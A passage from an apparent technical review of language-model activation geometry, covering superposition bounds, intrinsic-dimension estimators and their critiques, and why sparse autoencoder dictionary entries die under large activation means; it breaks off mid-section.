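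Variances proportional to 1/i are plausible. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) counted tokens in four text collections with four tokenizers and found that a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If a feature is rare and has a fixed strength when active, its variance is nearly proportional to its frequency. Feature frequencies may not follow the same pattern as token frequencies, but it would be surprising if all features had the same variance.

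The activations in the uneven cloud occupy more than 55 dimensions, even though their participation ratio is 55. The 55 strongest features account for only 47% of the variance, and the 9,000 weakest account for 24%. Keeping only the top 55 directions would remove most of the signal from most of the features.

However, uneven variances make weak features harder to read. Suppose all features are still active with probability 0.005, and feature i has strength 1/√i, which gives the 1/i variances. If a later layer reads a feature by taking a dot product with its direction, the ratio of signal to interference is about 143/√i, compared with 4.5 for every feature in the even cloud. The 1,000 strongest features are at least as easy to read as those in the even cloud, but the ratio for the weakest is only 1.4. To read the weakest features reliably, the model would have to remove the strong features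 first or read along directions that avoid them.

Feature directions can overlap heavily without making features harder to read. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction that represents a feature from the direction that a later layer uses to read it. Reading is accurate if a feature's reading direction is nearly perpendicular to the representing directions of the other features. The representing directions can be almost parallel to each other, and they prove that this increases the number of dimensions needed by only a constant factor.

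A variation on the invented cloud shows how much this can distort the measurements. If we place the 10,000 random directions in the 999 dimensions perpendicular to a direction u, and then add u to each of them, any two features have a cosine of about 0.5, and the coordinate along u counts the active features. The mean cosine between activations rises to about 0.98, and the participation ratio falls to 4 because half the variance lies along u. But a layer that reads along the original directions still reads every feature about as accurately as before, because those directions are perpendicular to u.

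Such extreme cases need vectors of unequal length. Garg and colleagues also show that if all the reading and representing vectors have length 1, accurate reading requires each feature's two vectors to line up and different features to be nearly perpendicular.

### How many features can change at once

If k features with continuous strengths are active, small changes in those strengths can move the activation in at most k independent directions. The intrinsic dimension near that activation is therefore at most k, however many features the model has. Adding features creates more combinations, each with its own flat piece of the set of activations, but doesn't raise the dimension of the pieces.

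*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which there are far fewer active features than dimensions, fewer dimensions than features, and fewer features than combinations of active features. For example, there are more than 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 active features out of 10,000.

The invented cloud is an extreme case because its strengths are always 0 or 1. Its points are isolated, so strictly speaking its intrinsic dimension is 0.

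### Whether independent features can give low estimates

There are so many possible combinations of features that no realistic sample contains two tokens with the same 50 active. A token's nearest neighbours therefore lie on different pieces of the cloud, and a nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension depends on how distances vary across the whole cloud. The estimate would not be 0 with fixed strengths, or 50 if the strengths were continuous.

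Distances between activations vary little in high dimensions. An activation with 50 active features usually shares none of them with another activation, so the squared distance between the two is about 50 plus the number of features active in the other. If that number averages 50 with a standard deviation of 7, the squared distance averages about 100 with the same standard deviation. Overlaps between feature directions add a smaller random amount.

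Among 10,000 other activations, the nearest is typically one with unusually few active features, at a squared distance of roughly 73. Raising this to about 74.1 doubles the expected number of neighbours. The radius then grows by a factor of √(74.1/73), or 1.0075. Since intrinsic dimension is the power m in N(r) ∝ rᵐ, the estimate is

m ≈ ln 2 / ln 1.0075 ≈ 90

A dimension estimate of 90 is far below the participation ratio of 909, even though every feature is independent. With 20 features active instead of 50, the same approximation gives about 70.

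The reported estimates for language models are mostly in the tens, and many are lower than this. Dependence between features could lower them, but so could other factors. The table below compares the sparse cloud with normally distributed clouds whose coordinates are independent. Its estimates are rough theoretical values for 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions.

| Cloud | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
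|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal variances | 1,000 | 190 |
| 10,000 sparse features, about 50 active | 909 | 90 |
| Normal, variance of coordinate i proportional to 1/i | 34 | 75 |
| Normal, variance of coordinate i proportional to 1/i² | 2.5 | 20 |

So an estimate of 20 rules out the even, sparse cloud, but the features could still be independent. The estimate could mean that features depend on one another, that very few are active at once, or that a small number of them account for most of the variance. The third explanation works best if those features vary on most tokens. A strong feature that is active on one token in 200 has less effect on the estimate, because a typical token and its nearest neighbours all lack it.

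One control is to shuffle each coordinate separately across tokens, which keeps its variance but removes its dependence on the other coordinates. If the estimate then rises, the coordinates must have depended on one another, but the features may still have been independent. For example, the sparse cloud has independent features, yet shuffling its coordinates would raise its estimate from 90 to about 190. This is because a token with few active features has a short activation, so its coordinates tend to be small together until they are shuffled.

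### What limits the number of features

The limit on how many features a model can store comes from the number of linear dimensions their directions occupy. Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions are needed for n features when at most k are active at once. Leaving out constant factors:

| How a later layer reads the features | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| Any method, including slow non-linear ones | k log(n/k) is enough |
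| A dot product for each feature | at least (k²/log k) · log(n/k); k² log n is enough |

The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so exponentially many can fit. The number active at once matters much more. The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that the standard recovery method fails abruptly when there are fewer dimensions than the first row gives.

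The proof of the lower bound shows why the bound depends on the number of linear dimensions. It uses an n × n matrix in which entry (i, j) is the response of feature i's reading direction to feature j. Accurate reading needs values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere, so the matrix has to be close to the identity. But every response passes through the d-dimensional activation, so the matrix's rank can't exceed d, and a low rank limits how close it can be to the identity. If all the feature directions lie in an r-dimensional subspace, the rank can't exceed r, and the bound applies with r in place of d. Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout doesn't improve the bound.

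In the invented cloud, the interference in each readout has a standard deviation of about √(50/1,000), or 0.22, against a signal of 1. With a detection threshold of 0.5, a layer would detect nearly all of the 50 active features, but it would also wrongly flag about 125 inactive ones. In 4,096 dimensions, there would be only about one false positive every 30 tokens. If the same features were confined to 40 dimensions, the interference would be 1.1, larger than the signal. A non-linear method would hardly help, because it would need roughly k log(n/k) dimensions, which is about 265 here.

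A small intrinsic dimension imposes no such limit. The invented cloud also has an intrinsic dimension of 0 in 4,096 dimensions, where 10,000 features are easy to read. Showing that low-dimensional activations leave no room for superposition would require evidence that they lie in a small linear subspace and that the model does not use the small variation outside it. Neither the participation ratio nor a nearest-neighbour estimate can provide that evidence.

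The k² in the second row is also a worst case. It comes from requiring accurate reading for every combination of k features, including those where all the interference has the same sign. Each overlap is about 1/√d, so k of them can add up to k/√d. In a random combination, the overlaps mostly cancel and leave about √(k/d). *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) shows that if reading only has to succeed with high probability, a number of dimensions proportional to k is enough.

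Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for the toy model's own readout. When the directions are spread evenly enough and overlap little, the readout identifies the active features in almost all random combinations of up to about d/log n features. It works for every combination only up to about √d features, which is 64 at a width of 4,096. The appropriate standard depends on what the model has to do. The paper on high-probability guarantees gives the example of "Christmas in July". A model that relies on Christmas and December occurring together could misread this unusual combination.

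Storing features is also easier than computing with them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises two 2024 results on networks that compute with features in superposition. One construction simulates circuits with about d^1.5 features per layer, and another comes close to d² by applying a threshold after each step. For d = 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors, that is about 32,000 and 1,000,000 features. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer can take only as many dot products as it has neurons, so it can't read out exponentially many features individually.

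### Overlaps between output vectors

To see whether real models come close to using the room these bounds allow, Liu, Liu and Gore examined the vectors that models use to score each possible next token. They first trained toy models with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, and controlled the amount of superposition by making training shrink or preserve the lengths of the feature vectors. With little superposition, the loss depended on the total frequency of the features that the model ignored. With strong superposition and fairly even frequencies, the loss and the average squared cosine between feature directions were both inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

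Liu and colleagues then measured the output vectors of four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with up to about 70 billion parameters. The average squared cosine between different tokens' vectors again fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, though the data were noisy and the researchers did not fit a line to them. They concluded that language models are in the strong superposition regime, because the models have far more tokens than dimensions and no token's vector has length zero.

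For tokens, this is true almost by design. A model needs a nonzero output vector for every token in its vocabulary, because a token with a zero vector would get the same score in every context. Vocabularies usually have tens of thousands of tokens, while these models have at most several thousand dimensions.

The 1/d trend is more informative, but about how evenly the vectors are spread rather than how many features there are. Random directions follow the same trend, and when vectors far outnumber dimensions, no arrangement can have an average squared cosine much below 1/d. A shared direction would keep the average higher. If output vectors had a mean cosine of 0.2 at every width, their average squared cosine would always be at least 0.04, whereas 1/d is about 0.0002 at a width of 4,096. The downward trend is therefore some evidence that output vectors in the wider models don't have a large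 shared direction, unlike the vectors in the narrow cone that Gao and colleagues described in 2019. The activations that the model multiplies by these vectors can still have one.

Liu and colleagues also found that the part of the loss that depends on model size falls as width to the power −0.91 (±0.04), close to the exponent of −1 in their toy models. This is weak evidence for superposition, because wider models also have more layers, and the researchers acknowledge that the loss due to limited depth could scale in a similar way.

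None of these results measures the features inside the model. Liu and colleagues describe treating tokens as features as a "naive mapping", and suggest that the vocabulary size may be a lower limit on the number of independent things in language. The geometry doesn't establish this limit, because a model could build 50,000 different output vectors by combining 1,000 perpendicular features, such as "plural", "verb" or "begins with a capital letter". The tokens would then outnumber the dimensions even though no two features overlapped. To test for superposition inside a model, researchers have to find the feature directions.

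## Estimates of intrinsic dimension and the challenge to them (2021 onward)

A model can store many features and still produce activations that vary in only a few ways around any one point. Cai, Huang and colleagues, who reported isolated clusters in 2021, also found low-dimensional structure in the activations of models like BERT. According to *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024), they were the first to do so. Later studies have mostly reported intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 40, in models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 dimensions.

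### From two distances to a dimension

All these estimates come from the distances between activations in a sample, usually of a few thousand. TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the distances from each activation to its nearest neighbour (r₁) and its second-nearest neighbour (r₂).

Suppose the points around an activation are evenly spread, at least as far out as the second neighbour. In m dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power m. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, which is 1/μᵐ. Therefore

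P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ⁻ᵐ

This means that ln(r₂/r₁) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/m, which gives the estimate

m ≈ 1 / (average of ln(r₂/r₁) over all activations)

A mean log ratio of 1 indicates a curve, and a mean of 0.5 indicates a surface. If the mean is 0.05, the estimate is 20, and the second neighbour is on average about 5% farther away than the first. The density of the points and the units of distance cancel in the ratio.

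Random error is a minor concern. If N ratios are independent, the standard error of an estimate m is about m/√N, or 0.5 for an estimate of 20 from 1,800 activations. But a small systematic shift in the distances can change a high estimate a great deal, since a mean log ratio of 0.05 gives 20 dimensions and one of 0.01 gives 100.

The result can also depend on the scale. Seen from closer than its own thickness, a crumpled sheet of paper is a three-dimensional solid. From a little farther away it is a two-dimensional surface, and from farther still the folds make it look three-dimensional again. Gride, which Denti and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets researchers choose the scale by comparing the distances to neighbours k and 2k. The number of neighbours doubles between these distances, so their ratio μ is close to 2^(1/m), or about 1.035 for 20 dimensions. Its exact probability density is

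f(μ) = m (μᵐ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / (B(k, k) · μ^(m(2k−1)+1))

where B(k, k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Gride chooses the m that makes the observed ratios most likely. With k = 1, it is the same as TwoNN. A third common method, the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) of Levina and Bickel, averages the log ratios between the distance to neighbour k and the distances to all nearer ones.

The usual advice is to choose k from a range where the estimate is stable, because noise distorts the estimate at small scales, and curvature and uneven density distort it at large ones. Cheng and colleagues chose k by eye for each model and text collection, mostly 32 or 64, and found that halving or doubling it changed the estimate little. This check is useful but covers a narrow range of distances, because in 20 dimensions the 128th neighbour is only about 11% farther away than the 16th.

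### A peak in the middle layers

Cheng and colleagues applied Gride to OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, which all have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and divided them into groups of 10,000. They kept only the last token's activation, since it is the only one that can depend on the whole sequence.

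The estimates were on the order of 10. In most of the models, a peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was largely over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to 23. All five models had another, usually lower, peak near the final layer. Cheng and colleagues also tried sequences of 128 tokens in two of the models and got very similar results.

The peak seems to depend on what the model has learned. Cheng and colleagues report that it is absent in untrained models, and that in Pythia the estimates grew and the peak sharpened during training. When they shuffled the words in the text collections before drawing sequences, the estimates stayed low in every layer. If only the architecture or word frequencies caused the peak, it should have remained after shuffling.

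Sequences that are nearest neighbours at the peak in intrinsic dimension tend not to be neighbours in the first layer, but tend to be neighbours at the peak of another model. Around the peak, small classifiers trained on the activations became worse at recovering the length of a sentence or the words in it. Their accuracy on tests of word order and plausibility was at or near its maximum within the peak. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak marks the first full linguistic analysis of the input.

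Cheng and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues (2023), which dealt mainly with image and protein transformers and included only a preliminary analysis of one language model. That study also found an early peak, but it found the most meaningful information in the valley after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest the difference in results may be partly due to method, because Valeriani and colleagues averaged the activations over each sequence and tested for meaning with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

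Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, link the peak to decisions instead. They studied 28 models answering multiple-choice questions and again used only the last token. With all three estimators, most estimates were between 5 and 37. The rise and fall was clear in the outputs of the feedforward blocks but much smoother in the residual stream. The model's answer, read from its intermediate activations, often became more accurate just after the peak.

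The larger Pythia models did not follow this pattern on arithmetic problems, where their accuracy began to rise after a low point in the estimates. Dimension in the last layer was also a poor guide to performance. It had a weak negative correlation with accuracy in the Llama family, but the correlation disappeared when Joshi and colleagues considered only models that did better than the baseline. They report a correlation between dimension and decisions and make no claim about cause. Low dimension in the last layer is unsurprising here, since the activation mainly has to distinguish between a few answer letters.

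### One text or many

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimated the dimension of each text's activations separately, instead of pooling activations from different texts. They applied Gride to all 1,024 token activations from each of 2,244 texts, in four of the model families that Cheng and colleagues had studied. The estimates were on the order of 10, compared with about 40 for last tokens from many different texts, and peaked in the early to middle layers.

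Within a single text, shuffling the tokens raised the peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found that shuffling removed it when they compared last tokens from unrelated texts. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared subject of tokens within a text, which keeps their activations related until shuffling disrupts the meaning. Last tokens from unrelated texts share much less. This explains why the estimate is lower within a text and why shuffling raises it there, but it doesn't fully explain why shuffling lowers the estimate across texts. That may happen because a model has less to build distinctive activations from when its 10,000 contexts are meaningless.

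The two studies also suggest opposite relationships between intrinsic dimension and prediction. Within each model, texts that were harder to predict had higher estimates in every layer. But when Cheng and colleagues compared models and text collections, better prediction went with a higher peak (a rank correlation of −0.46 between prediction error and peak height, p = 0.09). This is weak evidence, because there were only 15 combinations of model and collection. An earlier start to the peak was more strongly associated with better prediction (0.65, p = 0.01).

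Estimates of intrinsic dimension can be useful even if nobody knows what they measure. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise malicious prompts from the estimates in each layer of Llama-3-8B. For prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, it was 90% to 94% accurate on three datasets, but on one of these it was only 59% to 68% accurate for shorter prompts. In another, the harmless examples came from a general text collection, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell two sources of text apart.

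Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated intrinsic dimension from about 1,800 activations per layer, taken at every position in randomly chosen Wikipedia passages. Across six models, the highest TwoNN estimate per model ranged only from 19.2 in the smallest GPT-2 to 22.1 in Pythia-1B, although the models' widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. The MLE estimates peaked higher, between 23.1 and 29.8, and fell to between 11.2 and 17.4 in the last layer.

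| Study | Width | Activations | Estimator | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 4,096 | Last tokens of 10,000 sequences | Gride | Order of 10 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 768–4,096 | Last tokens of multiple-choice questions | MLE, TwoNN, Gride | Mostly 5–37 |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | 4,096 | All 1,024 tokens of one text | Gride | Order of 10 |
| Mabrok | 768–2,048 | About 1,800 tokens from several texts | TwoNN | Peaks of 19.2–22.1 |

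### Linear counts grow with width

Mabrok divides the peak estimates by the width and concludes that the models use only 1–3% of their dimensions. But this ratio compares two different kinds of dimension, and counting linear directions gives a very different answer.

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured both intrinsic and linear dimension in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and measured linear dimension as the number of principal directions needed to cover 99% of the variance. Linear dimension was on the order of 1,000 and grew in proportion to the model's width (a correlation above 0.99). Intrinsic dimension stayed around the order of 10 and had no significant relationship with width. Both results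 held for artificial sentences and for ordinary text.

The artificial sentences had a fixed pattern with 12 open positions, each filled from its own list of 50 words. Lee and colleagues reduced the number of independent choices from 12 to 6, 4 or 3 by tying neighbouring positions together in groups of two, three or four. They report that by the end of training, the intrinsic dimension reflected how many meaningful combinations the sentences allowed, while the linear count reflected superficial variety, measured by how well a standard compression program could shrink the text. They suggest that capable models recover the degrees of freedom in their input.

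That reading is hard to check against the size of the estimates. Suppose a model gives each of the 600 words its own perpendicular direction, so that 12 features are active in every sentence. The squared distance between two sentences is then proportional to the number of positions where they differ. Among 10,000 random sentences, an average of 0.7 differ from a given sentence in at most 8 positions, and about 15 differ in at most 9. Going from 8 to 9 widens the radius by 6% and multiplies the number of neighbours by 22, so

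m ≈ ln 22 / ln 1.06 ≈ 50

If the last token's activation recorded all 12 independent choices perfectly, the estimate would be about 50, because 10,000 sentences are a tiny sample of the 50¹² possible ones. A much lower estimate would suggest that the activation records some choices more strongly than others.

The contrast between the two counts might seem to show that activations lie on a curved surface that winds through thousands of linear directions. A flat cloud can produce the same contrast. Let the coordinates be independent and normally distributed. Give 98% of the variance to a series of directions in which direction i has a variance proportional to 1/i², and spread the other 2% evenly over all directions. For 10,000 points, the rough theoretical values are:

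| Width | Directions for 99% of the variance | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 554 | 25 |
| 4,096 | 2,106 | 25 |

The linear count almost quadruples while the nearest-neighbour estimate stays the same. Reaching the 99% threshold requires half of the 2% of variance that is spread evenly, so the linear count has to include about half of all directions. The nearest-neighbour estimate depends mainly on the few strong directions. Lee and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with curvature, but also with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

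The number of features a model can store depends on the number of linear dimensions. If that number grows in proportion to the model's width, the model has room for many more features than an intrinsic dimension of 20 seems to allow, provided it can read the weak directions.

### The case against the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer argue that these estimates don't measure intrinsic dimension, even in relative terms. Their simplest evidence comes from artificial data of known dimension. They drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of increasing dimension, and the TwoNN and MLE estimates fell further below the true value as the dimension rose. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a larger space made little difference, so the shortfall depends on the data's own dimension.

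The cause is a shortage of close neighbours. In m dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2ᵐ times as many points, or about a million times as many when m = 20. In a normally distributed cloud with 1,000 equally variable dimensions, the nearest of 10,000 points is typically about 93% as far away as a random one. The density of the cloud changes a lot over that distance, but the estimators assume it is constant.

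Researchers often respond by treating an estimate as a lower bound and comparing only the pattern across layers. This would work if the shortfall were consistent, but Schulte and Rügamer prove that the pattern can't match that of the true dimension either. A function is Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor. Most parts of a neural network are Lipschitz, although standard attention is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded.

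In the strict sense, the intrinsic dimension at a point x is a limit:

m(x) = limit of ln(probability within distance r of x) / ln r, as r shrinks to 0

A layer with Lipschitz constant L maps every point within r of x to within L·r of the image of x, so the ball of radius L·r around the image holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around x. Since ln(L·r)/ln r approaches 1 as r shrinks, the factor L has no effect in the limit. The layer therefore can't increase the dimension, for example by turning a curve into a surface.

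Again using last tokens, Schulte and Rügamer nevertheless found that estimates of intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers of the three language models whose mean cosines they had compared. The estimates also rose in image networks, even for images of a single category.

They add a more drastic result for language models, which is that the activations in a layer have dimension zero. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible prompts are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A layer turns them into a countable set of activations, and any countable set has dimension zero. They don't extend this result to images, because one can imagine a continuous change between two images but not between two words.

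### What the estimates follow instead

To find out why the estimates rise, Schulte and Rügamer looked at the distances to near and far neighbours. In early layers, these distances grew by similar amounts, which moved their ratios closer to 1. The width and the mean cosine couldn't explain this, since neither changed much between layers. The lengths of the activations grew in a similar way to the distances, so Schulte and Rügamer consider this expansion the likely cause.

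The estimates rise only if a layer adds differences that are similar in size for near and far neighbours. Making activations longer is not enough, because doubling every activation would double all the distances and leave their ratios the same. Suppose an activation's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.05, a ratio that corresponds to about 20 dimensions. If a layer adds a perpendicular component that contributes 3 to both squared distances, the distances become 2 and about 2.025, a ratio that corresponds to about 80 dimensions.

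This fits their other finding, that the estimates rise and fall with the entropy of the covariance spectrum. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest interpreting the estimates, like the entropy, as a sign of how widely the variance is spread.

Schulte and Rügamer's entropy curves are consistent with the compression valleys that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced to the first token. Schulte and Rügamer used only last tokens and subtracted the mean, and without the first token, the middle layers look spread out instead of compressed.

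Despite the match in shape, the estimates may contain information that isn't in the spectrum. One could test this by estimating the dimension of normally distributed points with the same covariance as the activations. If the result were the same, the estimate would give no evidence of curvature or of dependence between features. A lower estimate for the real activations would be evidence of structure that the spectrum doesn't capture.

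### Finite distances and earlier tokens

The theorem concerns ever smaller distances, while the estimators use the distances between actual samples. An estimate can therefore rise because of a real change in the data, even though the true dimension stays the same. For example, a thousand points on a strip 1 unit long and 0.00001 units wide are about 0.001 apart. The width has almost no effect on which points are neighbours, so TwoNN gives about 1. If a layer stretches the width to 1 unit, the strip is still two-dimensional, but TwoNN gives about 2 because the width now noticeably affects the distances between points.

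Something similar could happen in a language model when early layers amplify small differences between contexts. Schulte and Rügamer are right that the rising estimates do not track the dimension in the limit, but the rise may still be meaningful. They themselves propose interpreting it as a change in the spread of variance, which would be a real change in the activations.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to last tokens. It requires each layer's output to be a function of that layer's input, which is true of a whole image in an image network. But a last token's activation depends on the previous layer's activations at every position up to its own, as Schulte and Rügamer point out. For example, if 10,000 prompts of equal length all end in "the", the last token has the same activation in all of them before the first layer, so the cloud is a single point. After one attention block, the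 activations differ because the preceding words do, and no function of the last token's activation alone could turn one point into many.

Applying the theorem to a language model would require treating all of a prompt's activations at a layer as one vector. For a 20-token prompt and a width of 4,096, that vector has 81,920 coordinates. The intrinsic dimension of the set of such vectors can't increase from layer to layer, but that of the last 4,096 coordinates can, if we imagine the inputs as continuous. The reported rise in last-token estimates therefore doesn't by itself contradict the theorem. This objection doesn't apply to image networks that pass the whole image from layer to layer, which leaves only the difference between finite distances and the limit.

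The proof that the dimension is zero applies to language models but has few practical consequences. Schulte and Rügamer propose that any reliable estimator should at least not give values that increase across layers. For text, an estimator that always returned zero would meet this requirement and be exactly right, but it couldn't distinguish between any two models, layers or texts. The small-distance limit is a poor target for data made of separate points. Researchers want to know how the activations vary at distances that make a difference to the model.

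### Whether activations lie on a manifold

Many of these papers assume that activations lie on or near a manifold, a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat up close. Robinson and colleagues tested this assumption for token embeddings in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025). According to Mabrok, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the embeddings form a manifold, and even that they form a fibre bundle, a more flexible structure that locally looks like one space multiplied by another.

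This finding concerns the vectors that enter the first layer. Mabrok accepts it and proposes that later layers organise the activations into a smooth manifold, citing the low intrinsic dimension from layer 1 onward as confirmation. Low estimates in later layers are compatible with a manifold but can't confirm one, because TwoNN and the other estimators return a number for any cloud of points, whether or not it lies on a manifold. The 600-word example gives an estimate of about 50 even though its points are isolated.

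If the activations don't form a manifold, a single average can also be misleading, because the local dimension may vary from one activation to another. TwoNN averages the log ratios and then inverts the average, which gives more weight to regions of low dimension. If half the activations lie in regions of dimension 10 and half in regions of dimension 100, the mean log ratio is (0.1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.055, and the estimate is about 18. Averaging the local dimensions would give 55.

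These estimates reflect the combined effect of everything that varies between the sampled tokens. A feature manifold is a curve or surface that describes how the activation changes with one property, such as the day of the week, so evidence that a model represents particular quantities this way is separate from estimates of intrinsic dimension.

### What an estimate of 20 means

An estimate of 20 means that if a sphere around a typical activation is just large enough to reach its nearest neighbours, increasing the radius by 3.5% doubles the number of sampled activations inside. The estimate would be much higher if activations varied independently and equally in thousands of directions, but we can't tell from the estimate alone why the neighbours are this close.

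An estimate of intrinsic dimension is not a count of features, or even of the features active at once. It is not a reliable lower bound either, because a hundred points on the winding curve in 768 dimensions would give an estimate far above the curve's true dimension of 1.

Comparisons between estimates of intrinsic dimension are more informative than single estimates, provided the number of activations, the choice of tokens and the scale are the same. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of normal and shuffled text meets these conditions fairly well, although the best k sometimes differed between the two. The estimate on the order of 40 that Viswanathan and colleagues cite for last tokens should not be compared with Mabrok's 20, because the studies differ in all three respects.

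A larger sample could help show which kind of structure produces a low estimate. For a smooth 20-dimensional surface, the estimate should level off near 20 as the neighbours get closer. For a flat cloud whose variance in direction i is proportional to 1/i², the estimate keeps rising, from about 20 with 10,000 points to about 30 with a million, because smaller distances reveal weaker directions.

Varying k tests the same thing on a smaller scale. With 10,000 points from that flat cloud, Gride would estimate a dimension of roughly 13 at k = 16 and 10 at k = 64. Such a slow decline could easily be mistaken for a plateau, so approximate stability over a fourfold range of k is weak evidence for a smooth surface.

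## Sparse autoencoders trained on uneven activations (2023 onward)

Since 2023, researchers have mainly looked for feature directions with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. They have trained SAEs with far more directions than the activations have dimensions, and often present these dictionaries as evidence of superposition. But the offsets and uneven variances that complicate measurements of shape also affect which directions an SAE learns to use.

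### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE turns an activation x into a list of n strengths z, then uses them to build an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + e)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b

Each row of W detects one dictionary entry, and dᵢ is the direction that entry i contributes to the approximation. The SAE also learns a vector b, which it subtracts from the input and adds back to the output, and a list e, whose numbers make each entry easier or harder to activate. A typical dictionary for activations with 4,096 dimensions has 32,768 entries.

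Training reduces the squared error |x − x̂|² while keeping most strengths at zero. A ReLU SAE keeps them at zero by penalizing the sum of the strengths. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation, where k is often about 50, and sets the rest to zero.

The second equation has the same form as the linear account of features, so if a model stores many sparse features in nearly orthogonal directions, an SAE might recover them. However, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the practical success of SAEs does not directly test the superposition hypothesis. An SAE can only describe activations as sparse sums, so it will produce such a description for any set of points.

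### How a large mean kills dictionary entries

Many dictionary entries are dead features, meaning they never activate on any input. An entry in a ReLU SAE is dead if its value before the ReLU is always negative. In a TopK SAE, an entry can also be dead because its value is never among the k largest. A dead entry has no effect on the approximation, so training doesn't update its weights.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on different models. Almost no entries were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Most of the dead entries were dead before the first training step, although the researchers had expected large activation values to disrupt training gradually.

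At that point b and e are zero, and each row of W is a random vector w of length 1. With μ as the mean activation, the entry's value is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An entry whose weight on that coordinate is 0.01 gets a constant boost of 10 and activates on every input, while an entry with a weight of −0.01 never activates.

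Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ is the list of the coordinates' standard deviations, so ‖σ‖² is the total variance. Across random entries, the constant term has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. For a typical entry, the varying term has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d across inputs. If it is normally distributed, its largest value among N inputs is about C standard deviations, where C is the point that a normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N. An entry is dead if its constant term is too negative for even this value to raise it above zero, that is, if w · μ < −C‖σ‖/√d. The number of dimensions cancels, which leaves

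share dead by ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26. As γ grows, the share approaches one half, because half of all random directions point away from the mean.

The requirement in a TopK SAE is stricter, because an entry must also beat nearly all the others at least once. When γ is large, the entries with the largest constant terms win on every input, and

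share dead in a TopK SAE ≈ Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

This share includes entries whose values are always negative. With k = 64 and 8,192 entries, t is 2.42 and the limit for large γ is 99.2%.

There is a simple link to the mean cosine. If all activations have the same length, its square is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², so the mean cosine is γ²/(1 + γ²). A mean cosine of 0.9 therefore corresponds to γ = 3. The formulas then give:

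| Mean cosine | γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead in a TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0% | about 0% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 0.985 | 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 0.996 | 15 | 39% | 98% |

The first row matches the mean cosine that Schulte and Rügamer found in Llama-3.1-8B. The last row matches AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15 and about 98% of the entries were in fact dead at the start.

### Language models and biological models

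Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of entries that were dead before training, across 454 layers from 19 models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for entries dead under ReLU and 0.89 for those dead under TopK. They fitted no parameters, but layers of the same model are not independent evidence.

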